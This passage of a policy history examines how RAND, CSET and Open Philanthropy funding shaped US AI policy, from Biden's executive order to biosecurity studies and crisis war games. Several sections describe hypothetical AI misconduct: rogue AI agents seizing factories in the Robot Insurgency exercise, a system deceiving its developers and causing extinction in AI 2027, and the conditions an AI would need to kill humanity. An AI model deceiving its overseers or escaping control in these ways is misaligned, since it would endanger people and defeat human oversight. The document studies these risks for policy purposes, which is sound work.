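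Biden used the Defense Production Act, which gives presidents powers over industry for national defense, to make companies report on such models. The Commerce Department had 90 days to impose the requirement. Companies developing such a model, or planning to, would have to report their training plans, who held the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behavior) and how they protected the weights from theft. They would also have to report the results of red-team tests, in which people deliberately try to make a model do harm. Until the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued guidance on testing, companies had to report any tests they had run on specific dangers, including help with biological weapons and the possibility that a model could copy itself.

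The order set computing thresholds for reporting, which would apply until the Commerce Department chose its own:

- Models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations.
- Models trained mainly on biological sequence data with more than 10^23 operations, a threshold a thousand times lower.
- Computing clusters in a single data center with network links faster than 100 gigabits a second and a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations a second.

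A cluster at the third threshold would need about 12 days to perform 10^26 operations at its theoretical maximum speed. Real training is less efficient and takes longer. Alstott had described 10^26 as several times more than any earlier AI system had used, so the rule mainly targeted models that companies had not yet built.

The Commerce Department also had to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models on their machines. Foreign resellers of those services would have to verify their customers' identities. The White House science office had 180 days to write a framework encouraging sellers of synthetic DNA to screen their orders. Agencies that funded biological research would then require the researchers to buy from sellers who followed it.

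Nothing in section 4 let the government refuse or delay the release of a model. It did leave open the possibility of stricter rules by requiring the Department of Homeland Security to send the president recommendations for regulating models that could help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

### How closely the order matched Alstott's testimony

In September 2024 Senator Ted Cruz wrote to Matheny that the order "captures all six" of the recommendations in Alstott's Senate testimony.

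| Alstott's recommendation | Nearest provision in section 4 | How close |
|---|---|---|
| Owners of large computing clusters report them, secure them and check who runs very large computations | Owners report each cluster's location and capacity; cloud companies report foreign customers who train large models | Close on reporting, partial on customer checks, nothing on securing clusters |
| Developers protect models above 10^26 operations from theft | Developers above the same threshold report how they protect them | Same number, weaker duty |
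| Independent assessors check models, and developers may have to hold back unsafe ones | Developers report the results of their own tests, and NIST writes testing guidance | Weak |
| A safe harbor for sharing safety and security problems | No equivalent; a new board advises on security and incident response | None |
| Sellers of gene synthesis services and machines verify customers | A framework encourages customer screening, with conditions on federal research money | Close, but indirect |
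| Sellers screen genetic material above a set length | The same framework covers dangerous sequences but sets no minimum length | Close, but indirect |

Cruz's claim is too strong. Five of the six recommendations have some counterpart in the order, but in most cases Biden replaced a duty to do something with a duty to report on it, or with an incentive. A company could have complied by telling the government that its security was poor. It could also have released a model that failed its own tests, as long as it reported the results.

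The cluster thresholds differ as well. Alstott suggested covering clusters of more than 10,000 advanced chips. The order set its threshold at 10^20 operations a second, which 10,000 chips could reach only if each performed 10^16, several times the capacity of the best AI chips of 2023. Some clusters that he wanted reported would therefore have fallen below the order's threshold.

The 10^26 figure is the best evidence of a link. Anyone who wanted to cover the next generation of models and exempt existing ones might have picked the same round number, but the match is still striking. Some of the wording is similar too. Alstott warned of "nonstate actors" and falling "barriers" to biological attacks, and the order required companies to report tests on lowering the "barrier to entry" to biological weapons for "non-state actors." This is weaker evidence, because biosecurity specialists use those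 phrases all the time.

Some of the matching provisions had older origins. The identity checks on cloud customers extended Executive Order 13984, which President Trump issued on January 19, 2021, his last full day in office. Biden told the science office to build existing government guidance into the gene synthesis framework. Alstott was therefore recommending stronger versions of things officials were already doing.

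The White House could also have influenced the testimony. Alstott testified 41 days before Biden signed the order, which gave detailed instructions to so many agencies that the draft was probably well advanced by then. If RAND was already helping with it, he may have been telling senators about ideas that officials had already accepted or had proposed themselves. He had also worked in the White House, so he and the officials may have formed their views together. Dated drafts would show whether the ideas were in the order before he testified, but neither the White House nor RAND has published any.

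Other people clearly contributed to the order. Alstott's written testimony contains nothing like the order's lower threshold for biological models, its tests for self-copying, or its provisions on labeling AI-generated images and text.

### RAND's part in the drafting

Politico published *Think Tank Tied to Tech Billionaires Played Key Role in Biden's AI Order* in December 2023. According to the Senate Commerce Committee letter from Cruz, the article reported that RAND's senior information scientist (Alstott's title) and other RAND staff gave the White House "substantial" written drafts and worked particularly on section 4. Another summary, DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden's Executive Order* (2023), goes further and credits RAND with helping to draft "the final documents."

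Matheny told staff about RAND's help a few days before Biden signed the order. At an all-staff meeting that October, one employee worried that the connection with Open Philanthropy might damage RAND's reputation for rigor and objectivity, according to CryptoRank's *RAND's Role in Shaping Biden's AI Policy*, which also relies on Politico. Hiday acknowledged that RAND personnel had worked on the order and said that RAND's mission was to share research and expertise with policymakers. CryptoRank notes that he did not directly address the concern about objectivity. A RAND spokesperson later said that Matheny himself had "no role" in crafting the order, which does not contradict his account of his staff's work.

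RAND said it had made initial recommendations for some provisions, and Cruz accused it of trying to minimize its work. But an AI researcher quoted in Politico, according to Liberty Nation, thought the initial recommendations were the problem. The researcher would have considered RAND's work a "technical assistance operation" if it had helped officials write up their own priorities, but called it an "influence operation" because RAND was "the initial recommender for key provisions." By that standard, RAND conceded the more important point in its modest account of how much it wrote, since the person who first proposes a rule has more effect on policy than the person who drafts its clauses.

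That standard seems too strict, though. RAND runs four federally funded research centers whose purpose is to advise the government, and an adviser who could never raise an idea would not be much use. Officials also remained free to reject RAND's suggestions, and they did not adopt all of Alstott's. The order lacks the license he had proposed in private, and the independent assessments and holds on unsafe models he had recommended to the Senate. The White House may have disagreed with these measures or thought that only Congress could create them.

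The stronger complaint is that the public learned of RAND's part from a news report after the order took effect. People who wanted more in the order about biased hiring software could not know whose drafts they were competing with. Publishing a list of the outside organizations that supplied text would have answered that complaint without preventing anyone from helping.

### Open Philanthropy's gifts

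Politico and Cruz gave similar totals for Open Philanthropy's 2023 gifts to RAND, but they counted different sets of gifts. Politico's "more than $15 million" combined $5.5 million given in April for AI with $10 million given in May for biosecurity. Cruz's $16 million combined the same $5.5 million with $10.5 million given in October, and left out the biosecurity gift. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research* (2023) confirms the April amount, and Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* (2023) the October one.

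Both totals were therefore too low for the year. The three gifts add up to $26 million, or $30 million if the biosecurity gift was $14 million, as a later copy of Open Philanthropy's page lists it. That gift may have grown after Politico reported it.

| Date | Amount | Main uses | Who counted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | $5.5 million | Technology policy training and a research fund | Politico and Cruz |
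| May 2023 | $10 million, later listed as $14 million | Biosecurity research and training | Politico |
| October 2023 | $10.5 million | Training, research fund, RAND's graduate school, a China research center | Cruz |
| April 2024 | $2.5 million | Training and research fund | Neither |
| Undated | $5 million | Several initiatives | Neither |
| August 2024 | $6 million | Technology and Security Policy Center | Neither |
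| May 2025 | $2.5 million | Same uses as in October 2023 | Neither |

The gift that Open Philanthropy lists without a month may be the "July 2024 support" that later grant pages mention. The seven gifts total $46 million if the larger biosecurity figure is used. Some of this money, such as the support for the graduate school, had little to do with AI catastrophe.

Open Philanthropy let Matheny decide how to spend all seven gifts rather than choosing individual studies itself, which supports Hiday's claim that funders don't control RAND's findings. But it had chosen Matheny to make those decisions and trusted his judgment, so it had little need to give him instructions. In explaining the April 2023 gift, Open Philanthropy wrote that it was impressed with his earlier work on technology and security, including in the White House.

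Luke Muehlhauser, the Open Philanthropy official with a seat on Anthropic's board, recommended the April and October gifts for technology policy. By October, Matheny also had a role at Anthropic. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Technology and Security Policy Center* (2024) records that the August 2024 gift went to the center that Alstott directed, according to Cruz's letter. That gift came too late to have paid for work on the order. The two earlier technology gifts went partly into a fund for research useful to policymakers, which could have paid for such work, but no public record shows that it did.

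RAND would have survived without these gifts because it has its federal research centers. Its work on advanced AI may have depended much more on the gifts.

### Matheny's other posts

Matheny held senior technology and security posts in the Biden White House from March 2021 to June 2022, according to the Washington Examiner. He had earlier led the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, and he brought Benjamin Buchanan from there to help with AI policy. Alstott also worked with Matheny in the White House. Some of the officials who took RAND's help with the order in 2023 were probably dealing with recent colleagues.

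In September 2023 Matheny became one of five members of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company. Anthropic announced the trust on September 19, the day Alstott testified. Hiday said that RAND had reviewed the position for conflicts of interest and that Matheny was a "financially disinterested trustee." A trustee with no financial interest would not make money from AI rules that favored Anthropic. But Matheny had agreed to help oversee a company that expected to train models large enough to fall under the order, while his staff helped the government write it. Recusing himself from RAND's work on the order would have been the obvious precaution, and he may in effect have done so if the claim that he had "no role" is right.

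A year later, in September 2024, Cruz wrote that Matheny was still a trustee, but his only evidence was the 2023 announcement.

By then Matheny was also on the board of the Horizon Institute for Public Service, according to Cruz's letter. Horizon had placed fellows at RAND, so Matheny helped govern an organization that supplied staff to his own think tank. Open Philanthropy was funding both. These connections could explain why the same people kept appearing, but they do not show that anyone took orders. Donors often choose people who already agree with them, as the Washington Examiner acknowledged.

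### Reactions in Congress

On December 14, 2023, six members of the House Science Committee, three from each party, wrote to Laurie Locascio, the director of NIST, about its new AI Safety Institute. The institute was going to work on the testing that Biden had assigned to the agency. Frank Lucas, the Republican chairman, and Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat, led the letter. *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence in NIST AI Safety Research* (2023), from Valerie Foushee's office, names the others as Foushee, Haley Stevens, Mike Collins and Jay Obernolte. Concerned about transparency, the members asked how the institute would award money to outside researchers and oversee them, as Nextgov reported in *House lawmakers press for transparency in NIST's new AI grant funding* (2023).

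DailyAI's *Congress concerned about RAND's influence on AI safety body* (2023) presented the letter as a warning about groups like RAND. But the committee sent it a day before Politico reported RAND's role in the order, so the letter cannot have been a response to that article. The members may have heard about RAND in other ways, and their concern would certainly apply to it. An organization that recommends government testing and then receives government money to study testing has a financial interest in its own advice. Senator Bartlett complained about this conflict in 1963, and it would exist even if RAND had never taken money from Open Philanthropy.

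Cruz's letter of September 13, 2024, was much more hostile. He gave Matheny until September 27 to explain RAND's role in the order and to name everyone at RAND who had worked on it or advised the government about it. He also asked for a list of meetings and a list of federal grants and contracts concerning AI or misinformation since Biden took office, according to the Benton Institute's *Sen Cruz Sounds Alarm Over Industry Role* (2024). No reply from RAND appears to be public.

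Cruz relied on Politico's reporting for RAND's part in the drafting and added his own comparison with Alstott's testimony. He wrongly called Open Philanthropy "the charitable arm of these AI companies," meaning Anthropic and OpenAI, when its money came mostly from Moskovitz and Tuna. He also mentioned that Tasha McCauley, an adjunct scientist at RAND, had been on OpenAI's board until November 2023. But she was one of the former board members whose criticism OpenAI was answering in the Reuters report he cited, so she is a poor example of RAND's closeness to the company.

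Cruz also accused RAND of helping the administration censor Americans. He cited its contracts with the Department of Homeland Security for research on misinformation, and called section 4 a plan "to control speech." Most of what companies had to report concerned weapons, hacking and the security of their models. His claim had slightly more support in the order's definition of red-teaming, which included looking for "harmful or discriminatory outputs," and in the provisions on labeling AI-generated content. But those provisions required officials to study labeling methods and apply them to the government's own material, and section 4 gave no one the power to remove a post.

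Cruz's argument about censorship drew attention away from his better question of who had written the order. The House members had asked a narrower question about money in a bipartisan letter, and that question would have been easier for an agency to answer.

### Revocation and the ideas that survived

Cruz's letter quoted an April 2024 RAND paper by Todd Helmus and Bilva Chandra, who warned that a new president could overturn the order and suggested that Congress consider more permanent legislation. Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, the day he returned to office, and three days later signed Executive Order 14179, on removing barriers to American leadership in AI. Cruz, by then chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, later questioned another nonprofit, the Future of Privacy Forum, about its support for the "now-rescinded" order and its use of federal grants, according to the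 committee's *Sen. Cruz Investigates AI Nonprofit for Potential Misuse of Taxpayer Funds*.

RAND's help put several of its ideas into government policy within months, but a president could remove them with one signature. Congress could have made them last, and 40 congressional staffers received Alstott's proposal in April 2023, but Congress did not pass a licensing law.

The idea that government should examine the most powerful models before their public release survived. In June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) calls a notable departure for an administration that had favored deregulation. According to the text in the Federal Register, the order's voluntary framework lets developers give federal agencies access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before releasing it to other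 trusted partners.

Trump's order is closer in one respect to Alstott's testimony than Biden's order was. Alstott wanted someone other than the developer to assess a model before release, whereas Biden asked only for the developer's own test results. Trump's order lets officials test the model themselves, although a company can decline to take part and nobody can make it delay the release.

Biden's order chose which models to cover by the amount of computing power used to train them. Trump's order uses classified tests of what a model can do in cyberattack and defense, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The main scenario has changed too, from an amateur making a pathogen to an AI system finding serious software flaws faster than anyone can fix them.

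Arnold & Porter ties the 2026 order to reports that companies and the White House were already restricting access to models that could find such flaws on their own. By then officials had actual systems to worry about, which they had mostly lacked in 2023. The resemblance alone is not enough to credit RAND with the order.

Trump's order does not include Alstott's license. It expressly rules out using the order as authority for mandatory licensing or for any requirement that companies get permission before releasing a model. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) thinks officials added that language to address concerns raised during drafting.

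## RAND's tests of catastrophic scenarios and its exercises with officials

When Jeff Alstott told senators in September 2023 that existing AI models could help terrorists cause a pandemic, RAND was still running an experiment on that question. If Open Philanthropy's money led RAND to report what the funder expected, this experiment was a likely place for that to happen. The funder ranked AI and engineered pandemics among the gravest dangers, and Alstott oversaw the group of projects that included the experiment. But RAND reported that chatbots had made no measurable difference. It has since published both more and less alarming work on AI catastrophes and led officials through imaginary AI crises.

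### The biological attack study

Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024), in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, asked whether a chatbot gives would-be attackers more help than the internet does. They put 45 researchers, 27 from RAND and 18 from the consulting firm Gryphon Scientific, into 15 teams of three. In the main comparison, 12 teams each played one of four attackers (a doomsday cult, a domestic terrorist group, a terrorist faction trying to destabilize a region, or a private military company) and had seven weeks, with up to 80 hours per person, to write an attack plan. For each attacker, one team had only the internet, a second also had one chatbot, and a third had a different chatbot. RAND did not name the chatbots, which dated from the summer of 2023.

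Four experts in biology and four in security scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). They first scored each plan alone. Then they met for two days, and the experts who had given each plan its lowest and highest scores explained their reasoning before everyone scored it again. Mouton and colleagues combined the biological and operational scores by multiplying them and taking the square root, which kept strong logistics from making up for unworkable biology. A plan that scored 5 for one and 1 for the other got 2.2, while a plan that scored 3 for both got 3.

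| Attacker | Internet only | Internet and chatbot A | Internet and chatbot B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.21 | 2.87 | 1.98 |
| 2 | 4.32 | 5.11 | 3.24 |
| 3 | 3.57 | 2.37 | 3.24 |
| 4 | 2.99 | 4.22 | 3.37 |
| Average | 3.52 | 3.64 | 2.96 |

Teams with a chatbot averaged 3.30, 0.22 points less than teams without one. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large nearly two-thirds of the time. The judges considered none of the teams' plans satisfactory.

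Twelve teams are too few to rule out a modest effect. Mouton and colleagues estimated that they could have detected a difference of about one point, but would have needed ten times as many teams to confirm a difference of 0.22 points. Their figures imply a 95 percent confidence interval for the chatbot's effect of about 1.2 points worse to 0.8 points better.

Differences between the teams mattered more than the chatbots did. Two extra teams whose members knew little about biology or AI finished last and third from last despite having chatbots. Another extra team, skilled at getting around chatbots' safeguards, scored highest. Mouton and colleagues credited its careful reading of published research rather than the chatbot. However, only four judges scored that team, and its plan did not go through the group discussion that had lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average.

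The design had other limits. One chatbot refused so many questions that its users went back to searching the web, and the study did not test models without safeguards. The teams only planned attacks, and laboratory work would probably have been harder. Four of the eight judges came from the two organizations that had supplied the teams. Mouton and colleagues also cited the rarity of biological terrorism as evidence that such attacks are difficult, counting 36 among 209,706 terrorist attacks over 50 years. They gave the share as 0.0001 percent, but it is about 0.017 percent. That is still tiny, so the error doesn't change their argument.

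### How the result reached policymakers

RAND published the design and some early impressions in October 2023, the month President Biden signed his executive order. It reported in *Policy Currents*, its newsletter for policymakers, that chatbots could produce "concerning outputs" and described two of them. RAND said it did not yet know whether these outputs went beyond what people could already find online. The following January, it reported the final result in the same newsletter, saying that existing chatbots were "not capable of helping" with such an attack.

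RAND's claim that chatbots "do not increase the risk" of a biological attack by a non-state actor was firmer than the experiment allowed, and Walsh (2024) objected to it in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. Mouton and colleagues were more careful in the report, writing on page 17 that their results "do not and could not disprove the existence of risk," but a busy aide was more likely to see the newsletter than that warning. Christopher Mouton also warned that later models might provide the help that these had not, according to DailyAI.

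The result weakened the more alarming reading of Alstott's testimony and was closer to Dewey Murdick's view that attackers could already find the instructions online. Mouton and colleagues cited Deborah Raji, who had told Politico that such material was "stuff that you can literally Google."

Critics accused the effective altruism movement of spreading the scenario, but some people in it helped publicize the finding against it. The person who posted *RAND report finds no effect of current LLMs* on the Effective Altruism Forum had shared earlier claims about chatbots and pathogens in the movement's newsletter, and thought it important to "boost this negative result."

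The episode is good evidence that RAND did not simply report what its funder, Open Philanthropy, feared. But the finding gave Open Philanthropy little reason to complain, because RAND recommended further tests with more models and more people. Someone worried about future AI could accept the result and still want to fund the next study.

### Later papers on biological risk

RAND published a different conclusion the next year. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argued that newer models could already guide a motivated user to develop a biological weapon. They thought that earlier assessments had underestimated the danger by assuming that an attacker needs hands-on skill that nobody can learn from text. They gave examples of people without formal training who had done difficult technical work.

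Brent and McKelvey tested whether models could correctly explain the steps involved, while Mouton's teams tested whether models gave an advantage over other sources. Brent and McKelvey did not compare people who had a chatbot with people who had only the internet, so a model that explained every step could pass their test even if a library would have served the attacker just as well. The models had also improved between the two studies, so both conclusions could be right for their time. Measuring how much the extra help had grown would require a new comparison of teams, with newer models and many more people.

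An aide could therefore write "RAND found" in a memo in support of either view, and would have to explain the methods for a senator to know which to trust. RAND's earlier reports had asked whether there was a danger, but a third, published in August 2026 and described in Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), advised on what to do about it. It treated AI-enabled bioweapons as a potentially catastrophic but manageable risk and proposed nine strategies aimed at different kinds of attackers.

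### Could AI cause human extinction?

In 2025 Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at RAND, and two colleagues published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. They considered three ways AI might kill everyone: starting a nuclear war, creating and spreading pathogens, and deliberately altering the climate. The researchers analyzed these scenarios rather than playing them out, though The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) called them simulations.

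Extinction is much harder to cause than catastrophe. As Vermeer explained in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, people are so numerous and widely scattered that even a terrible disaster would probably leave survivors. A disease that killed 99.99 percent of eight billion people would leave 800,000 alive. A nuclear war that used every existing warhead would probably leave survivors too. Vermeer also thought ordinary climate change was unlikely to cause extinction, but was more concerned about someone deliberately producing huge quantities of far more powerful greenhouse gases.

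An AI system would also need to have human extinction as a goal, gain control of physical systems, get help from people or deceive them, and keep running after nobody was left to maintain it. Vermeer and his colleagues thought this combination would be extremely hard to achieve, but they did not rule it out. ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist* reports that Vermeer considered pandemics a bigger threat than the other two routes. He opposed shutting down AI research but favored stronger safety measures and risk planning, according to the article.

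Vermeer wrote that pandemics and nuclear war worried him "more so than AI doom." His study gives little support for asking Congress to treat extinction as the likely result of AI. It is much less reassuring about smaller disasters, since a war or pandemic that fell well short of killing everyone could still kill millions. His analysis does not undercut Alstott's scenario of one person causing millions of deaths.

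RAND has also published eight possible futures involving artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually taken to mean AI that could do any intellectual task at least as well as a person, and told readers of its *Policy Currents* about them. Some of the eight were not catastrophic. Across these publications, RAND's conclusions varied more than its critics' account would predict, and more than its subjects did. Vermeer, for example, doubted that AI would wipe out humanity, but his RAND study still examined the possibility.

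### Playing through an AI crisis

RAND also presents AI scenarios to officials as games. Its "Day After AGI" exercises last two hours, need no preparation and usually have 10 to 16 players. Most simulate a meeting of the Principals Committee, the group of cabinet-level officials who advise the president on national security. RAND's staff write the crisis, and a facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. The players discuss what is happening, consider options prepared for them and recommend what the president should do. The crisis then changes, often for the worse, and the players repeat the process.

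RAND's Rich Girven counted 52 sessions, nine scenarios and more than 1,400 hours of play when RAND published its first report on the series in October 2025. The count on RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* page is now "hundreds." The players include researchers, technologists and industry leaders as well as policymakers, so the total number of sessions overstates how many officials RAND has reached.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) has the most detail RAND has published about who played its scenarios. It lists by type the players in the four groups that played in spring 2025. They add up to 50, of whom 17 were current or former government officials. Eleven of the 17 were in the last group, which had only officials. The third group had one official and eleven analysts from RAND or elsewhere. The views the report attributes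 to "participants" are therefore mostly those of researchers, many of them presumably from RAND.

The serving officials included political appointees, civil servants and military officers, and came from the intelligence agencies and the Departments of War (formerly Defense), State, Treasury and Commerce. RAND started with offices that worked on AI, added agencies with national security duties, and then invited people recommended by earlier invitees or its own AI experts. It also invited policymakers who had shown an interest in AI. This is a sensible way to find willing participants with something to contribute, but it probably missed officials who thought the subject was exaggerated.

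The exercise opens with a cyberattack on driverless cars, drones, robots, power and water systems that kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who did it. A week later, the players learn that AI agents acting on their own caused the attack, have spread around the world and are taking over factories. Smith and colleagues say they "chose to lean into" the loss of control over AI because people often describe it as potentially very large in scale, although it was unclear how it might happen.

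The players' advice in the first round depended on whom they blamed for the attack. If it was China, they saw an act of war and wanted to prevent further moves, for example against Taiwan. If it was terrorists, they wanted an international coalition that included China. If it was a rogue AI, they wanted China's help to lock down networks quickly. They could not easily prepare to fight China while asking for its cooperation, so they considered it very important to find out who was behind the attack.

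By the second round, players in every group wanted a way to strike back at the AI. Their ideas ranged from isolating one data center to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. They also wanted a back channel to Beijing, ways to shut down selected machines, and backups for critical infrastructure. Players in two groups disagreed about whether the public should destroy infected machines. Some thought the danger might justify it, while others thought it would wreck equipment the country needed.

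RAND published these discussions by theme, without names or a transcript. Its notetakers recorded what players asked for and what their discussion implied would be useful, and RAND analysts then picked out the main issues. The list of wanted capabilities is therefore partly RAND's interpretation. RAND paid for the work with its operating income and gifts from donors including Open Philanthropy, Good Ventures and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. RAND stated that donors have no influence over its findings.

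### How much the opening decides

RAND has published reports on other scenarios in the same two-round format, so readers can compare what players concluded from different openings. The last report in the table is based on sessions in Europe.

| Exercise | Sessions | What RAND's scenario put in front of players | What players emphasized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot Insurgency | 4 | An unexplained cyberattack, then rogue AI agents spreading worldwide | Identifying the attacker, shutdown plans, a back channel to China |
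| Two Moonshots | 6 | China starts a $200 billion program to reach AGI in a year, then a U.S. company claims to have AGI and asks for government support | Checking technical claims, helping or working with AI companies |
| Viral Uplift | 10 | An AI-generated virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic, while states and other groups race for similar weapons | Biological surveillance and early warning |
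| European cyber exercise | 3 | Criminals exploit a government-backed AI model, then an equally capable open-weight rival appears | Agreed thresholds for a crisis, independent testing of models |

An exercise's opening scenario settles many of the questions that officials would have to argue about in real life. In the second round of Robot Insurgency, players could debate how to fight a rogue AI, but not whether one was likely. Viral Uplift started with a kind of disaster that RAND's 2024 study had not found chatbots made more likely, although newer models and tools for designing viruses might make it more plausible. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 119 players still discussed whether AI was a "game changer" for biological threats or merely strengthened existing ones. But a group that has just played through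 an imaginary pandemic will probably want better disease surveillance whatever it decides about AI.

The effect of a scenario's opening was clearest in players' attitudes toward China. In Robot Insurgency, where the AI turned out to be the enemy, players in every session favored working with China. In Two Moonshots, where China was the rival from the start, players were divided. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*, found that players who worried most about falling behind wanted to speed up American AI or counter China's progress. Those who emphasized safety were willing to give up some of America's lead to reach an understanding with China.

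Players in Two Moonshots therefore gave opposite advice after the same opening, depending on which danger they considered greater. This is the best evidence in the series that players do not simply absorb the lesson a game's writers intended. They kept the priorities they arrived with, though the scenario's subject made a race with China feel more urgent than, say, the use of AI in hiring.

A twist can push players toward a particular remedy too. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions for senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France, which RAND Europe developed with the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, a Canadian research institute. In the first round, the government could put pressure on a company it had funded. The second round introduced an open-weight model, which anyone could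 download and run, with few safeguards. That took away the government's leverage, and preventing the misuse of open-weight models became one of the main topics of discussion. If the second round had instead introduced a flaw in the company's product or a spy inside the ministry, the officials might have discussed different problems.

That exercise had some advantages over Robot Insurgency. All 15 to 20 players in each session were senior officials, and criminals using AI for cyberattacks were a more familiar threat than AI agents taking over factories. RAND based the story on the 2026 International AI Safety Report, so players could look up the evidence behind it.

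Girven wrote that the aim of the American series was "not prediction but preparedness," which is a fair defense of exercises that open with unlikely events, since the practice can be useful even if those events never happen. The researchers who write the scenarios need not think them likely, either. Vermeer, who found that extinction would be very hard to bring about, and Benjamin Boudreaux, who had testified to Congress about facial recognition, were both co-authors of the Robot Insurgency report. The risk is that officials remember an exercise as a forecast, or ask for money to prepare only for the disaster they rehearsed.

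RAND planned to run Robot Insurgency again, giving players different options and resources. It would learn more about how its openings affect players if it gave some groups a version in which the alarm turns out to be false and ordinary criminals carried out the attack. If those players still asked for the same capabilities, the requests would be more useful to a budget committee.

### AI 2027 and Intelligence Rising

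Other groups have used games to explore AI futures. In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published AI 2027, a detailed story about a fictional American company, OpenBrain, that uses AI to speed up its own AI research. In 2027 the company finds signs that its best system is deceiving it, while a Chinese rival is only months behind. The story then splits into two endings. In one, the company and the government press on, and AI eventually kills nearly everyone. In the other, they slow down and keep control of AI, but a small group of people ends up with enormous power.

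The authors drew on about 25 tabletop games while writing the story. They have since offered a game based on it, in which players take roles such as the president, the head of the leading company, China's leadership and the AI systems themselves. In Robot Insurgency, by contrast, the AI never communicates, and players complain that they cannot guess its motives. A person playing the AI can bargain or lie, but that person's idea of what an AI would want can then determine the outcome.

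Intelligence Rising is a tabletop game about competition between the United States and China and between companies such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu. Facilitators ran 43 games over four years, far more than RAND reported for any one scenario. They concluded that AI races are destabilizing, that international cooperation is crucial for avoiding catastrophe, and that companies' interests are hard to align with governments'. These conclusions may well be right, but a game that makes its players compete in a race is likely to produce them either way. Players do have more freedom than in RAND's exercises, because they shape the future during the game instead of being given one in a scenario.

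There is less public documentation of officials playing these two games than of officials taking part in RAND's exercises. The best-documented contact between an official and AI 2027 is Vice President JD Vance's reading of it. In May 2025 he told Ross Douthat, a New York Times columnist, that he had read the paper and was worried about the subject. He said he had not listened to Douthat's podcast interview with Kokotajlo. He didn't say who, if anyone, gave him the paper.

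A published story can therefore reach a top official without a fellow, a witness or a private briefing, and everyone else can read the same text. This avoids the secrecy that troubled critics of Alstott's licensing proposal, but the host of a podcast that officials listen to is no more neutral than a committee aide in choosing which scenario gets attention.

Reading AI 2027 did not commit Vance to its authors' remedies. When Douthat asked whether the United States could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he did not know, because China might carry on. In the version of the story that ends in catastrophe, the same fear leads the Americans to press ahead. Three months before the interview, Vance had told a summit in Paris that he was there to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety. The story may have made him more willing to discuss the danger, but he could have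 held his view of China without reading it.

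## CSET, CNAS and the competition with China

The race with China that worried Vance was also the main AI scenario at two think tanks that Open Philanthropy funded, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS). Both studied catastrophic risk, but human extinction was a minor subject for them. CSET is the clearest case of a think tank whose staff turned their own idea, restricting China's supply of advanced chips, into American AI policy.

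### The grant that started CSET

Open Philanthropy gave Georgetown $55 million over five years in January 2019 to launch CSET. In *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, it explained that, unlike China hawks, it thought security officials were often too focused on technological superiority, which does not prevent accidents or arms races. It also thought that pursuing superiority single-mindedly could make the worst risks of AI much worse.

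That argument came from *Technology Roulette*, a report that former Navy secretary Richard Danzig wrote for CNAS. Open Philanthropy had paid for Danzig to present his ideas to officials, including in about four speeches to the military and intelligence agencies. Helen Toner, who handled a 2017 grant for this work, later helped found CSET and became its interim executive director in 2025.

Open Philanthropy also worried that a think tank on AI and security might provoke regulation too early, and said it would have to reconsider its support for CSET if Jason Matheny, the first director, left. Matheny went to work at the White House in March 2021, and that August Open Philanthropy gave CSET another $38.9 million. His successor, Dewey Murdick, told The Hoya that the first grant had been a risk and the second was "validation funding" (*CSET Receives $42 Million Grant, Set to Self-Fund Through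 2025*).

CSET announced a $42 million increase in its funding in 2021. Open Philanthropy lists grants of $8 million in January and $38.9 million in August, which, with the founding grant, bring its total to $101.9 million.

One aim of the founding grant was to prepare people for "key roles within the policy community." By 2021 CSET could report that it had former staff at the National Security Council, the White House science office and Congress, and current staff serving as fellows in both the legislative and executive branches. The funder had announced this goal two years earlier, although critics later treated the movement of staff into government as something they had uncovered.

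### CSET's research and its donors

By 2021 CSET had more than 50 full-time staff and had published over 120 reports. Murdick said Open Philanthropy's money let researchers choose the most important topics without having to meet short-term targets. CSET says in its *Funding Policy* that it sets its agenda from policymakers' questions and its staff's ideas, and that it does "not advocate for policies," although its publications may assess which actions would improve security. In practice the two can be hard to distinguish. Several CSET scholars wrote reports calling for tighter controls on chip sales to China, which most readers would consider advocacy.

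Much of the work concerned China and the resources AI depends on. CSET wrote about the importance of AI chips a year before the pandemic shortages made them front-page news, and its online tool shows where China is catching up in chipmaking. Its workforce researchers track where the United States trains AI specialists and where employers need them. For a study of military AI, its researchers examined nearly 3,000 Chinese defense contract awards to see which companies supply the People's Liberation Army. CSET's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) says this study informed congressional oversight of chip exports. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, was the main speaker at a conference based partly on the study.

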